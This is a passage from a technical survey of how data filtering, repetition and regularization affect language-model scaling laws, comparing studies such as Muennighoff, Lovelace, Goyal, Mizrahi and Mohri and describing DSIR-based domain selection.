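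Mizrahi and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to many more models, but with their own filter, which favours pages similar to benchmark questions. For loss on held-out text from the same dataset, the data exponent β was 0.33 both without filtering and when the filter kept only the top 10% of the text, with nearly identical uncertainty ranges of about 0.30 to 0.38.

For loss on the correct answers to ARC-Easy questions, filtering appeared to raise the exponent β from 0.36 to 0.50, but the ranges for the two estimates overlap, as they do on most of the other benchmarks. The fitted floor also rose, from 0.38 to 0.51 bits per byte of text. As with the image experiments, an error in the fitted floor could explain some of the apparent change in β. If the fitted floors were accurate, unfiltered data would eventually give the lower loss.

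Work on machine translation suggests that removing noisy text reduces the amount of data needed by a constant factor. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which moderate noise in the training data mainly shifted the loss curve and left its exponent unchanged. *ScalingFilter* reports that better text has a higher "model scaling exponent", but that number describes how to divide compute between model size and data. It equals β/(α + β), where α and β are the exponents for how loss falls with model size and with data. It can rise because α falls, so it doesn't show that loss falls faster with more data.

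The clearest evidence for a changed exponent comes from models that learn from images and captions. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) divided web data into groups by quality and fitted a separate curve to each. The exponent, which sets how quickly error falls with the number of examples seen, was largest for the best 10% of the data and steadily smaller in the worse groups. The larger exponent helps only while the developer still has new examples from the best group.

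## What it costs to repeat a small selected dataset

The more strictly a developer filters a pool, the sooner the remaining text runs out. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, while *Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) lists 36 trillion for the Qwen 3 models. A developer who trained on that many tokens using only DCLM-Baseline would go through it more than nine times. The dataset also contains repeated text already. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that near-duplicates made up 33% of a small version and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many web files. These near-duplicates remained because the dataset's makers had searched for duplicates only within separate portions of the crawl.

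Developers routinely make dozens of passes over a dataset when training on images, but most early developers of large language models made only one. The benefit of strict filtering depends on how much a model learns from repeated tokens.

### The effective-data law

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out. They kept the Chinchilla law but replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller, effective number:

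D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (passes minus one), and R* is a constant, which they estimated at about 15. Each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. For a dataset of 10 billion tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Average worth of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 10 billion | – |
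| 4 | 40 billion | 37 billion | 91% |
| 16 | 160 billion | 105 billion | 63% |
| 40 | 400 billion | 149 billion | 36% |

However long training continues, the effective number never exceeds 160 billion.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion tokens once. On 19 language tasks, performance didn't drop significantly until after about four passes. Benchmark results also improved when they kept the quarter of the text with the lowest perplexity and went through it almost twice, but not when they removed duplicates and went through the rest four times.

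### When more passes raise the loss

In this formula, extra passes can stop lowering the loss but can never raise it. Muennighoff and colleagues saw loss rise in some runs and acknowledged that their law didn't model this. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), Muennighoff's team left most of those runs out when fitting the law.

Lovelace and colleagues count repeated tokens as fully useful and add a separate penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text:

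L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P·R·N/U

D is now the total number of tokens processed, including repeats, and P is a constant. The penalty grows with each repeat and is larger for big models and small datasets. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the law to 153 training runs, with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, and up to 16 passes. Among the runs with repetition, the law explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data law refitted to the same runs. A version with four constants explained 99%. In that version, the penalty grows roughly as R^1.7, so each pass increases it by more than the previous one did.

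With their fitted constants, including P = 0.023, the simple version predicts these losses for two models trained on 200 million unique tokens:

| Passes | 125 million parameters | 500 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.05 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 3.71 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 3.47 | 3.32 |
| 8 | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| 16 | 3.29 | 3.67 |

The smaller model does best with about 14 passes and the larger one with about five. By eight passes, the larger model no longer outperforms the smaller one.

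Lovelace and colleagues then tested the laws on new runs. For a given dataset and compute budget, they worked out which model size and number of passes each law predicted to be best, and trained that model. With 500 million unique tokens, the results were:

| Compute (operations) | Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| | Effective data | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
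| | Overfitting penalty | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| | Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| | Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Developers who followed either of the older laws would have used twice the compute and got a worse model. The new law also led to the best average on 19 benchmark tasks, but that evidence is weaker. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated one of their runs, its perplexity barely changed, but its benchmark average moved by more than the new law's lead over the next-best result in any of the three tests.

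Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to put extra compute into more passes rather than larger models. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants used in the earlier fit, which came from another group's training runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff's own single-pass runs. Lovelace and colleagues refitted them to those runs, which raised the figure to 99%, and found that the older law then also favoured larger models and fewer passes.

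### Choosing the number of passes for a larger model

The best number of passes falls as the model grows only if the dataset stays the same size. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared runs on repeated text directly with runs on fresh text, and found that the harm from repetition depended on nearly the same quantity, R·N/U. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 on general web text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best number rose slightly with model size when both the total training tokens and the repeated text grew in proportion to the model.

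The usual figure of four passes also depends on how long training lasts. Chai and Xiong estimate that repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes if the run processes up to 20 tokens per parameter, but only after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Repeating each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of going through the whole dataset before starting again, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

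The number of passes over a fixed collection of specialised text that works best for a small model may be too many for a larger one. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) drew 80% of the training text from repeated collections of 100 million tokens each and the rest from fresh web text. On mathematics and code, a model with 50 million parameters did slightly better with 16 passes than with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 nats lower than 16, with half the training. This held in all 12 pairs of runs.

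Their remedy is to use smaller models to shortlist how many passes to try on the larger one. They train models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters at seven numbers of passes, and measure how far each loss is above the lowest for that model size. They then extrapolate these gaps to the larger model and keep the three numbers of passes with the smallest predicted gaps. The shortlist was 4, 8 and 12 for medical papers, and 8, 12 and 16 for court decisions. When they trained the 520-million-parameter models at all seven settings, the best was 8 for medical papers and 12 for court decisions, both of which had been shortlisted. Reusing the best setting from the 80-million-parameter model would have raised the loss by 0.85 nats for the medical papers and 2.49 for the court decisions.

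The shortlist method would have taken about a third as much compute as testing every setting at full size. But each extra pass in these experiments also added fresh web text and lengthened the training run, so the results don't isolate the effect of repetition.

### Regularization

Developers can reduce the damage from repetition with weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero throughout training, making it harder for the model to memorise particular texts. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty constant P from 0.023 to 0.007, about 70%.

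Strong weight decay raises the loss when all the text is new, so it helps only if the developer repeats the data enough. With 250 million unique tokens, the predicted point at which it starts to help was about 3 × 10^18 operations. At about three times that many operations, strong weight decay lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model can get from a fixed dataset if compute is unlimited. They started with 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary weight decay, making the model larger soon stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes for each. When they also tuned weight decay, loss fell steadily as the models grew. The best weight decay for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, with 8 passes over the data.

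Ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions, worked better still. The lowest loss with the standard method was 3.75. Kim and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the loss would approach 3.43 for ever larger models with strong weight decay, and 3.17 for ever larger ensembles of ever larger models. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the standard method achieves with 3.75 times as much text.

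Using such an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single model can achieve most of its improvement. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one model, an eighth of the ensemble's total size, on a mixture of that text and the original data. This smaller model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

In tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the fitted data exponents for the standard method, strong weight decay and ensembling were nearly the same, between 0.23 and 0.24. Strong weight decay and ensembling therefore seem to reduce the data needed by a constant factor without changing the exponent.

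The savings were less clear when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. But the ensemble benefited from smaller training batches, which the 73-billion-token run did not use. For a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens, smaller batches raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5%, and repeating the data added only 1.3 points more. Stronger weight decay did not help here.

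### Repeating good text or using more of the pool

Fang and colleagues tested whether a strictly filtered dataset is still worth using when a developer has to repeat it. They compared DCLM-Baseline with its source, RefinedWeb, which is about ten times larger. Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and processed 252 billion tokens. This table shows the average score on 22 tasks when that budget consisted of one or more passes over DCLM-Baseline text:

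| Passes | Unique tokens | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

With suitable weight decay, ten passes over the filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, still beat a single pass over RefinedWeb. But Fang and colleagues expect a developer with much more compute than data to do better with a few passes over RefinedWeb than with very many over DCLM-Baseline.

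Aynetdinov and colleagues found a larger advantage in German, which has much less web text than English. They kept about 5% of the documents in a German web dataset, a total of 28 billion tokens. Models with 350 million parameters trained for 3.6 passes over this text averaged 39.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 34.4% for models trained for one pass over 100 billion unfiltered tokens. For models with 1 billion parameters, doubling the training to 7.2 passes raised the average by another two points.

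The overfitting penalty helps explain why repetition did so little harm in German. With P = 0.023, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.005 nats for the 1-billion-parameter German model after 7.2 passes, but about 0.10 nats for Fang's largest experiment after ten passes. The German dataset had 28 unique tokens per parameter, while Fang's repeated dataset had only two.

A filter also has to select well for repetition to be worthwhile. Aynetdinov and colleagues trained a model for 4.8 passes over another group's filtered German dataset, and it averaged 33.1%, worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

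Higher-quality text does not seem to be any safer to repeat. Lovelace and colleagues reran their experiments on FineWeb-Edu and got a penalty constant of 0.022, almost the same as for ordinary FineWeb text. Fang and colleagues also found no sign that their better datasets could be repeated more. The kind of text may matter more than its quality, but the evidence conflicts. Chai and Xiong found that heavy repetition did the most harm with very predictable text, such as code. Li and colleagues, who mixed the repeated text with fresh web pages, found that the best number of passes was higher for text with lower loss.

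Developers can also repeat some documents more than others. When Fang and colleagues had plenty of good text, using one copy of each of the best documents worked about as well as any scheme with repeats. When the pool was smaller and more repetitive, training on up to five copies of each of the best documents and fewer copies of poorer ones gave a score of 41.2, compared with 40.4 for choosing as many different documents as possible.

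### How repetition reduces the saving from pruning

Suppose a filter keeps the best tenth of a pool of one trillion tokens, and each kept token is worth three ordinary ones the first time a model sees it. If repeats lose value at the same rate in both datasets, the effective-data law gives the following advantage for the filtered text:

| Training tokens | Passes over the kept tenth | Advantage in effective tokens |
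|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 | 3.0 times |
| 400 billion | 4 | 2.8 times |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 2.3 times |
| 4 trillion | 40 | 1.2 times |

In the last row, the developer who kept the whole pool has gone through it only four times and has lost little to repetition.

The overfitting penalty counts against very strict filtering. For a fixed number of training tokens, keeping half as much text doubles both the number of passes and the number of parameters per unique token, so the penalty more than quadruples. Strong weight decay lowers the penalty, but it still rises steeply as the kept fraction shrinks. A filter that suits a short training run can therefore be too strict for a long one. Mohri and colleagues found that with enough compute, even the unfiltered pool can work better than a filtered one.

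## How the best amount of filtering changes with compute

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal and colleagues gave the first clear evidence that a filter can help a short training run and harm a long one. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, on either a raw pool of 128 million pairs from the web or the 10% of those pairs that passed the filter used to build the LAION dataset. This filter uses an existing CLIP model to judge how well each caption fits its picture. After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data led by an average of 7.5 percentage points across 18 tasks. The lead then shrank, and after about 450 million pairs the model trained on raw data was ahead.

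By that point, the first model had trained on each of its 12.8 million pairs about 35 times, and the second had trained on each of its pairs three or four times. Good examples are scarce and lose value with each repeat, so eventually a model learns more from a mediocre example it hasn't seen before. Goyal and colleagues call this the quality-quantity trade-off.

### A half-life for usefulness

Their law starts from the usual power law, in which error equals d + a/n^b. Here n is the number of pairs processed, d is a floor and a is a constant. The exponent b measures how useful the data is, and it shrinks with repetition. After k repeats it is

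b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the half-life, the number of repeats after which b has halved. With an exponent of 0.18, doubling the number of pairs processed cuts the error above the floor by about 12%. With half that exponent, it cuts the error by only 6%.

Goyal and colleagues ranked the pairs with T-MARS, which hides any writing in a picture and then scores how well the caption matches what remains. The best tenth of the pool had an exponent of 0.18, and the fourth-best tenth had an exponent of 0.10. After four passes, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth-best tenth.

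The law predicts the result of combining several tenths of the pool by averaging their exponents and lengthening the half-life in proportion to the number of tenths. For ImageNet accuracy, it predicts that keeping the best 10% of the pool works best for runs of up to about 100 million pairs, counting repeats, 20% for runs of up to 350 million, and 30% beyond that. A model trained on the best 10% has seen each pair about 8 times by 100 million, and one trained on the best 20% has seen each pair about 14 times by 350 million.

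Training on the raw pool eventually gave better results than training on the data kept by one strict filter, but a looser filter still helped. In the longest runs, of 640 million pairs, keeping the top 30% by T-MARS score worked best.

These numbers may not apply to larger pools or to text. CLIP training compares each picture with many captions besides its own, so doubling the pool quadruples the possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues warn that with a pool ten times larger, raw data might take much longer to match filtered data. Language models don't learn from such comparisons, but repeating filtered text can also eventually make it less useful than raw text. In the earlier example, where a filter keeps the best tenth of a trillion-token pool, the effective-data law implies that the filter's advantage disappears at about 5.2 trillion training tokens, or 52 passes over the kept text.

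### Looser filters without repetition

Language models can benefit from looser filtering even when they never see a page twice. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues ranked the pages in Nemotron-CC, a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, by their similarity to benchmark questions. They trained models on the top 3%, 10% and 30%, and on the whole dataset. The longest runs used 152 billion tokens, and even the top 3% contains about 190 billion, so no run needed to repeat a page.

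Strict filtering gave the best accuracy for small amounts of compute, and looser filters overtook it as compute grew. For models with the best balance of size and data, the best share to keep, as a percentage, was

F = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

where C is training compute in arithmetic operations. Sixteen times the compute therefore doubles the best share. On a second dataset, RefinedWeb, the shift was slower, with F = 6 × 10^−3 × C^0.14. The two formulas give these shares:

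| Training compute | Nemotron-CC | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4% | 4% |
| 10^22 | 13% | 7% |
| 10^23 | 22% | 10% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 189% | 33% |
| Compute at which the share reaches 100% | 4 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^30 |

The 189% is impossible because a developer can't keep more than the whole dataset. A power law has no upper limit, so the formula is unreliable for very large runs. Mizrahi and colleagues chose a power law because it was simple and fitted their results, but they note that another shape, such as an S-curve, might work better as the share approaches 100%. They had only four levels of filtering to fit, and their largest run for these fits used about 6 × 10^21 operations, so even the figures for 10^23 operations are extrapolations.

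The formula also doesn't account for repeated data. The best-balanced models in these experiments used about 11 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations would need about 8.5 trillion tokens, more than Nemotron-CC contains.

The best share of data to keep seems to depend more on model size than on the length of training. When Mizrahi and colleagues fixed the model at 6.6 billion parameters and added only training tokens, the best share grew as the number of tokens to the power 0.13. In the main experiments, parameters and tokens both grew roughly as the square root of compute. If the same 0.13 applies at every model size, the rest of the shift comes from larger models. A tenfold increase in parameters would then multiply the best share by about 2.3, and a tenfold increase in tokens by about 1.3. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that large models can learn from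 noisier and more varied text, while small ones need more carefully selected data.

### Training on the raw crawl

Nemotron-CC and RefinedWeb are already cleaned versions of Common Crawl, so keeping 100% of the data in these experiments still means training on filtered text. Mohri and colleagues tested the raw crawl itself, to find the lowest loss each dataset could give, however much compute that took. They drew random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often for many passes. On the smallest pool, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions, ranging from English-only text to DCLM-Baseline.

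They measured average loss on two filtered web datasets, C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and on Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic text. If anything, this choice should favour the filters, because the test text is mostly English, while most of the raw pool failed the English filter.

Filtering was clearly better for the model with 15 million parameters. Even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes over the pool, raw text looked unlikely ever to overtake four of the five filters. With 330 million parameters or more, raw text eventually beat all five, and larger models reached that point with less training. The lowest loss on raw text was 3.37, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and the loss was still falling as model size increased. When Mohri and colleagues plotted the best loss for each amount of compute, raw text went from the worst dataset to the best as compute increased. The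 trends on three easy benchmarks were similar but noisier.

Because DCLM-Baseline keeps only about 14 million tokens of a pool this small, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the 87 million in their RefinedWeb sample. Raw text and the looser filters still did better than DCLM-Baseline with a large enough model and enough training.

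Higher weight decay might have helped the filtered datasets more and delayed the crossovers, because those datasets were smaller and the models repeated them more. Mohri and colleagues tuned weight decay between 0.1 and 0.5, but Lovelace and colleagues found that a value of 1.0 greatly reduced the harm from repetition.

### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of text that any sensible filter would remove. For the first, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and joined them in random order. For the second, they took real web pages from outside the pool and shuffled the words within each page. In the most extreme case, the shuffled text was eight times the size of the original pool.

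Both kinds harmed the smallest model, but the harm shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, most models trained on a shuffled mixture overtook the one trained on the clean pool after about 11 billion training tokens. Only the model trained on the eight-to-one mixture had not caught up when training ended at 100 billion tokens.

Shuffled pages still contain useful information. After "The capital of France is Paris" is shuffled, "France" and "Paris" still appear together, so a model can learn that they are related. These pages also came from outside the pool, so they contained information that the clean pool lacked. By 11 billion tokens, the model using the clean pool had been trained on each page about 16 times. The experiment therefore shows that a large model can learn more from new, damaged text than from another repeat of intact text, but it does not show that damaged text is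 as good as new, intact text.

The random strings are a purer test because they contain no information about English. With these strings added, larger models still came closer to matching results from the clean pool, and adding 20% random text lowered the loss. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the strings may have acted as regularization, or that a model can learn something from their word lengths and spaces.

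Shuffling did harm predictions at the start of a document. After several words, a model can adjust its predictions according to whether the words are in a sensible order. The first word has no earlier words to guide its prediction, so that prediction reflects the mixture of normal and shuffled pages the model was trained on. The advantage of one shuffled mixture disappeared when Mohri and colleagues measured loss only on the first token.

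### Why capacity matters

Mohri and colleagues explain the role of model size with a simple mathematical model. The data comes from k tasks, which might be English prose, shop listings and legal notices. The inputs for different tasks lie in perpendicular directions, so the model can always tell them apart. In each task, the output depends on one direction of the input, plus noise. The model is a matrix of rank r, which means that it can represent at most r independent patterns. Its lowest possible squared error is

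noise + σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + …

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure how much each pattern contributes to the outputs, from the largest to the smallest. A pattern counts for more if its task is more common.

Suppose each task has its own pattern, with squared values of 5 for shop listings, 3 for legal notices and 1 for English prose. A rank-1 model does best by learning the shop listings, so it learns nothing about prose. A developer who wants it to predict prose well should filter out the other two. A rank-3 model can learn all three patterns, so filtering doesn't help.

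This explains how junk can become harmless, but not how it can help. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out overfitting. It also assumes that tasks are perfectly separable, which is an idealisation. The result for the first token shows what happens when a model can't tell good text from bad.

### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

Mohri and colleagues sampled from a version of Common Crawl that contains 240 trillion tokens in full. To estimate when raw text would beat RefinedWeb at that scale, they compared the two on larger and larger pools. They counted a crossover when a model trained on raw text reached a lower loss than a model of the same size reached after any amount of training on RefinedWeb. The first three columns below show their approximate results for a 1-billion-parameter model and the compute these imply. The last column scales each crossover up to 240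 trillion tokens, assuming that model size grows in proportion to the pool and the number of passes stays the same.

| Raw pool (tokens) | Passes at crossover | Compute at crossover | Scaled to 240 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 4 × 10^18 | 5 × 10^29 |
| 2 billion | 3 | 4 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^29 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 6 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^29 |

Mohri and colleagues fitted curves to the crossovers for several model sizes and extrapolated in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes over the pool. Both gave about 10^30 operations, but for very different models. The first would have about 17 trillion parameters and train for 42 passes over the crawl, while the second would have about 170 trillion parameters.

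The simple scaling in the table gives nearly the same answer, probably because a larger model needs fewer passes and total compute stays roughly the same. The projection depends on these proportions holding for a pool 24,000 times larger than any Mohri and colleagues tested. In the simple scaling, compute grows as the square of the pool size. If it grew as the power 1.8 instead, the estimate from the largest pool tested would fall by a factor of about seven.

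Each line is also fitted to only one point per model size, so a close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Mohri and colleagues found some of the crossovers by extrapolating loss curves beyond the end of training. A model can also be too small for raw text ever to overtake filtered text. With 80 million parameters, raw text overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest pool, but Mohri and colleagues predict no crossover on the largest.

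Mohri and colleagues put the largest known pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the projected crossover needs about 2,000 times as much compute. They cite a forecast of 10^29 operations by 2030, which is a tenth of what the crossover needs. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is limited.

### Why the estimates differ

The Nemotron-CC formula reaches 100% at 4 × 10^25 operations, while Mohri and colleagues put their crossover near 10^30. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

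| | Mizrahi and colleagues | Mohri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | Nemotron-CC or RefinedWeb, both already cleaned | Raw Common Crawl |
| Filter | Similarity to benchmark questions | RefinedWeb's rules |
| Repetition | None | One pass to more than 100 |
| Measure | Accuracy on the benchmarks that the filter targets | Loss on three text collections |
| Unfiltered pool becomes best | 4 × 10^25 or 1.4 × 10^30 | About 10^30 |

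The starting pool is probably the most important difference. Nemotron-CC contains no raw junk, and 1.9 trillion of its tokens are synthetic text that language models wrote by rephrasing web pages. Keeping all of it harms performance less than keeping all of Common Crawl, so it makes sense that the unfiltered version outperforms filtered versions with less compute.

Measuring accuracy on the targeted benchmarks favours the filter, which should delay the point at which unfiltered data wins. Leaving out repetition also favours the filter, because in a long training run strictly filtered text would run out and have to be repeated. Mohri and colleagues include repetition, which helps the larger raw pool.

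The estimates of 1.4 × 10^30 for RefinedWeb and 10^30 for the raw crawl are close only by coincidence. The first is the compute at which a developer should stop filtering RefinedWeb any further, and the second is the compute at which RefinedWeb's own rules stop being useful. The first kind of estimate differs by a factor of more than 30,000 between two cleaned web datasets, so neither number is a reliable forecast. The evidence that the best amount of filtering falls as compute grows is much stronger than the evidence for how quickly it falls.

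### Overfitting sooner but tolerating more junk

Larger models overfit repeated text sooner, but junk text harms them less. Both effects come from spare capacity, which lets a large model memorise a small dataset, or learn the patterns in junk without losing those in good text.

Filtering worsens overfitting by shrinking the dataset, so the model repeats it more often. In the simple law of Lovelace and colleagues, the overfitting penalty is proportional to the number of repeats times parameters per unique token. Suppose a model with 330 million parameters trains on 1.34 billion tokens. With a raw pool of 670 million tokens, it makes two passes, and the penalty is about 0.01 nats. With only the 87 million tokens that pass RefinedWeb's rules, it makes about 15 passes, and the penalty is about 1.25 nats. This comparison assumes that a junk token reduces overfitting as much as any other unique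 token, which nobody has measured directly.

A small model does better with filtered text because it overfits less and has no spare capacity for low-quality text. As the model grows, both effects favour a looser filter. Goyal and colleagues mostly saw the effect of repetition, while Mizrahi and colleagues saw the best amount of filtering shift without any repetition. The two effects occur together in the experiments on the raw crawl.

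Fang and colleagues provide further evidence that model size and repetition interact. They found that repeated DCLM-Baseline text could beat fresh RefinedWeb text, but that it lost this advantage after fewer repeats when they made the model larger without adding training tokens. It could also do worse than RefinedWeb when it contained too few unique tokens for the size of the model. These results fit a crossover at much higher compute, where developers have too little filtered text for the computing power available.

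A larger model can overfit scarce data sooner than a smaller one and still reach a lower loss. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models with 101 million to 805 million parameters on mixtures of scarce and plentiful text. In one test, 100 million tokens of German made up 20% of the training mixture, and the rest was unrepeated English text. The smallest models' loss on German levelled off or kept falling. The larger models' loss eventually rose, but only after it had reached a lower level than the smallest models' loss.

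### False statements and other limits

Large models may be able to ignore random strings, but a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if enough pages give it. They analyse this with a model that answers each question by a weighted vote of similar training examples. If p is the share of the vote for the right answer, filtering lowers the loss by

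−ln[p + (1 − p) × w/c]

where w is the share of wrong examples that the filter keeps and c is the share of right ones. Filtering helps only if w is smaller than c. With a filter that keeps half of the right examples and a tenth of the wrong ones, the gain is about 0.08 nats when 90% of the vote is right, and 0.5 nats when only half is.

To see which case is closer to the web, they searched the crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had a language model judge whether the pages supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. In the other three subjects they checked, supporting pages also outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to one. If p is about 0.94, as the astronomy figures suggest, even a perfect filter would gain only about 0.07 nats.

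This small check covered textbook subjects, and most of the pages that matched the keywords neither supported nor contradicted the answer. It gives little evidence about subjects where popular errors outnumber corrections. The crawl also predates 2023, so it contains little AI-written text, and Mohri and colleagues don't know whether such text would do harm.

Mohri and colleagues trained only dense models, which use every parameter for each token. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may be less stable and need more careful data selection. The experiments also leave out post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. A small random sample contains few duplicate pages, but the full crawl contains many, so 240 trillion tokens may be worth less than the projection assumes. They doubt that this would change their general conclusion.

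They also gave every page equal weight, although a developer can keep ordinary text and train more often on the best pages. Sedova and colleagues tested this by mixing high-scoring pages from DCLM with the unfiltered version of the same dataset. They varied how strictly they chose the high-scoring pages, and measured loss on the texts used as good examples for the quality classifier. The top 5% of pages worked best in runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, but the top 10% did better than the top 5% in longer runs. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%, because the model had trained on the smaller set too many times.

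## How domain relevance and task relevance are measured

Most filters for web text apply one general standard of quality. A developer who wants a model for a particular job, such as answering medical exam questions, also needs to know which text suits that job. Domain relevance is how closely a text resembles the exam in subject, genre or source. Task relevance is how much training on the text improves the model's score on the exam.

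A hospital's notice about visiting hours is relevant to the domain because it mentions wards, nurses and patients, but the exam has no questions about visiting hours. A chapter on conditional probability may never mention medicine, yet it can help a model work out how likely a patient with a positive test is to have the disease. The two kinds of relevance often coincide. For example, a pharmacology chapter on drug interactions shares the exam's vocabulary and explains facts the exam tests.

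Domain relevance depends only on the texts, but task relevance also depends on the model. If L(M) is the average loss of a model M on the exam's correct answers, the task relevance of a text x is

L(M) − L(M after training on x)

A positive value means that the text helped. Xu and colleagues similarly define high-quality data as data that improves a stated objective, given the model's current state. By this definition, a second copy of the pharmacology chapter has little task relevance for a model that has learned the first, although its domain relevance is the same. A page of exam questions with wrong answers closely resembles the exam but can lower the model's score.

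### Measuring resemblance

The most widely tested measure of resemblance for pretraining text is DSIR, which Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*. It needs only a pool and a sample of text from the target task, without labels. The method counts single words and pairs of adjacent words in both, sorting them into 10,000 buckets to keep the tables small. Each document in the pool then gets a weight

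w = p_target / p_pool

where p_target is the probability of the document's terms according to their frequencies in the target text, and p_pool is the same probability for the pool. The method treats terms as independent, so the weight is a product of one ratio per term.

Suppose "aspirin" makes up 0.1% of the words in the exam questions and 0.01% of those in the pool, a ratio of 10, and "dose" has a ratio of 4. If we ignore word pairs, the document "aspirin dose" has a weight of 10 × 4 = 40. If "hospital" has a ratio of 10 and "parking" has a ratio of 0.1, the document "hospital parking" has a weight of 10 × 0.1 = 1. DSIR draws documents at random in proportion to their weights, so on any draw it is 40 times as likely to pick the first document as the second. Drawing at random, rather than keeping the highest-weighted documents, makes the selection resemble the target text as a whole.

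DSIR takes very little computation. Xie and colleagues used it to select 100 million documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, in 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores. The method assumes that word frequencies capture relevance, so a lesson that explains probability with coins and dice gets a low weight when the target text uses different words, even if training on the lesson would help.

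Weights also depend on length. In typical pool text, the average logarithm of the ratios is negative because the pool's own frequencies fit that text better than the target's do. If the average is −0.1 per term, a document with 200 terms gets a weight about 22,000 times smaller than one with 100. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) notes this preference for short documents and tests a version that averages the logarithms instead of adding them. Xie and colleagues largely avoided the problem by splitting their text into pieces of equal length.

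A domain classifier works like the quality classifiers described earlier, but its good examples are text from the target task. For a document with score s, s/(1 − s) estimates the same ratio that DSIR uses. Keeping only the highest-scoring documents favours text that is distinctive of the target over text that is common in it, which is the drawback Nait Saada and colleagues found.

Embedding similarity compares a document with a target example by meaning instead of words, using the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. This can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", but it requires running a network over every document, or over a sample and then training a faster classifier to predict the scores. The developer must also decide whether a document should be close to many target examples or very close to one. Xie and colleagues tried a version of DSIR with neural features,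 and it did no better than word counts.

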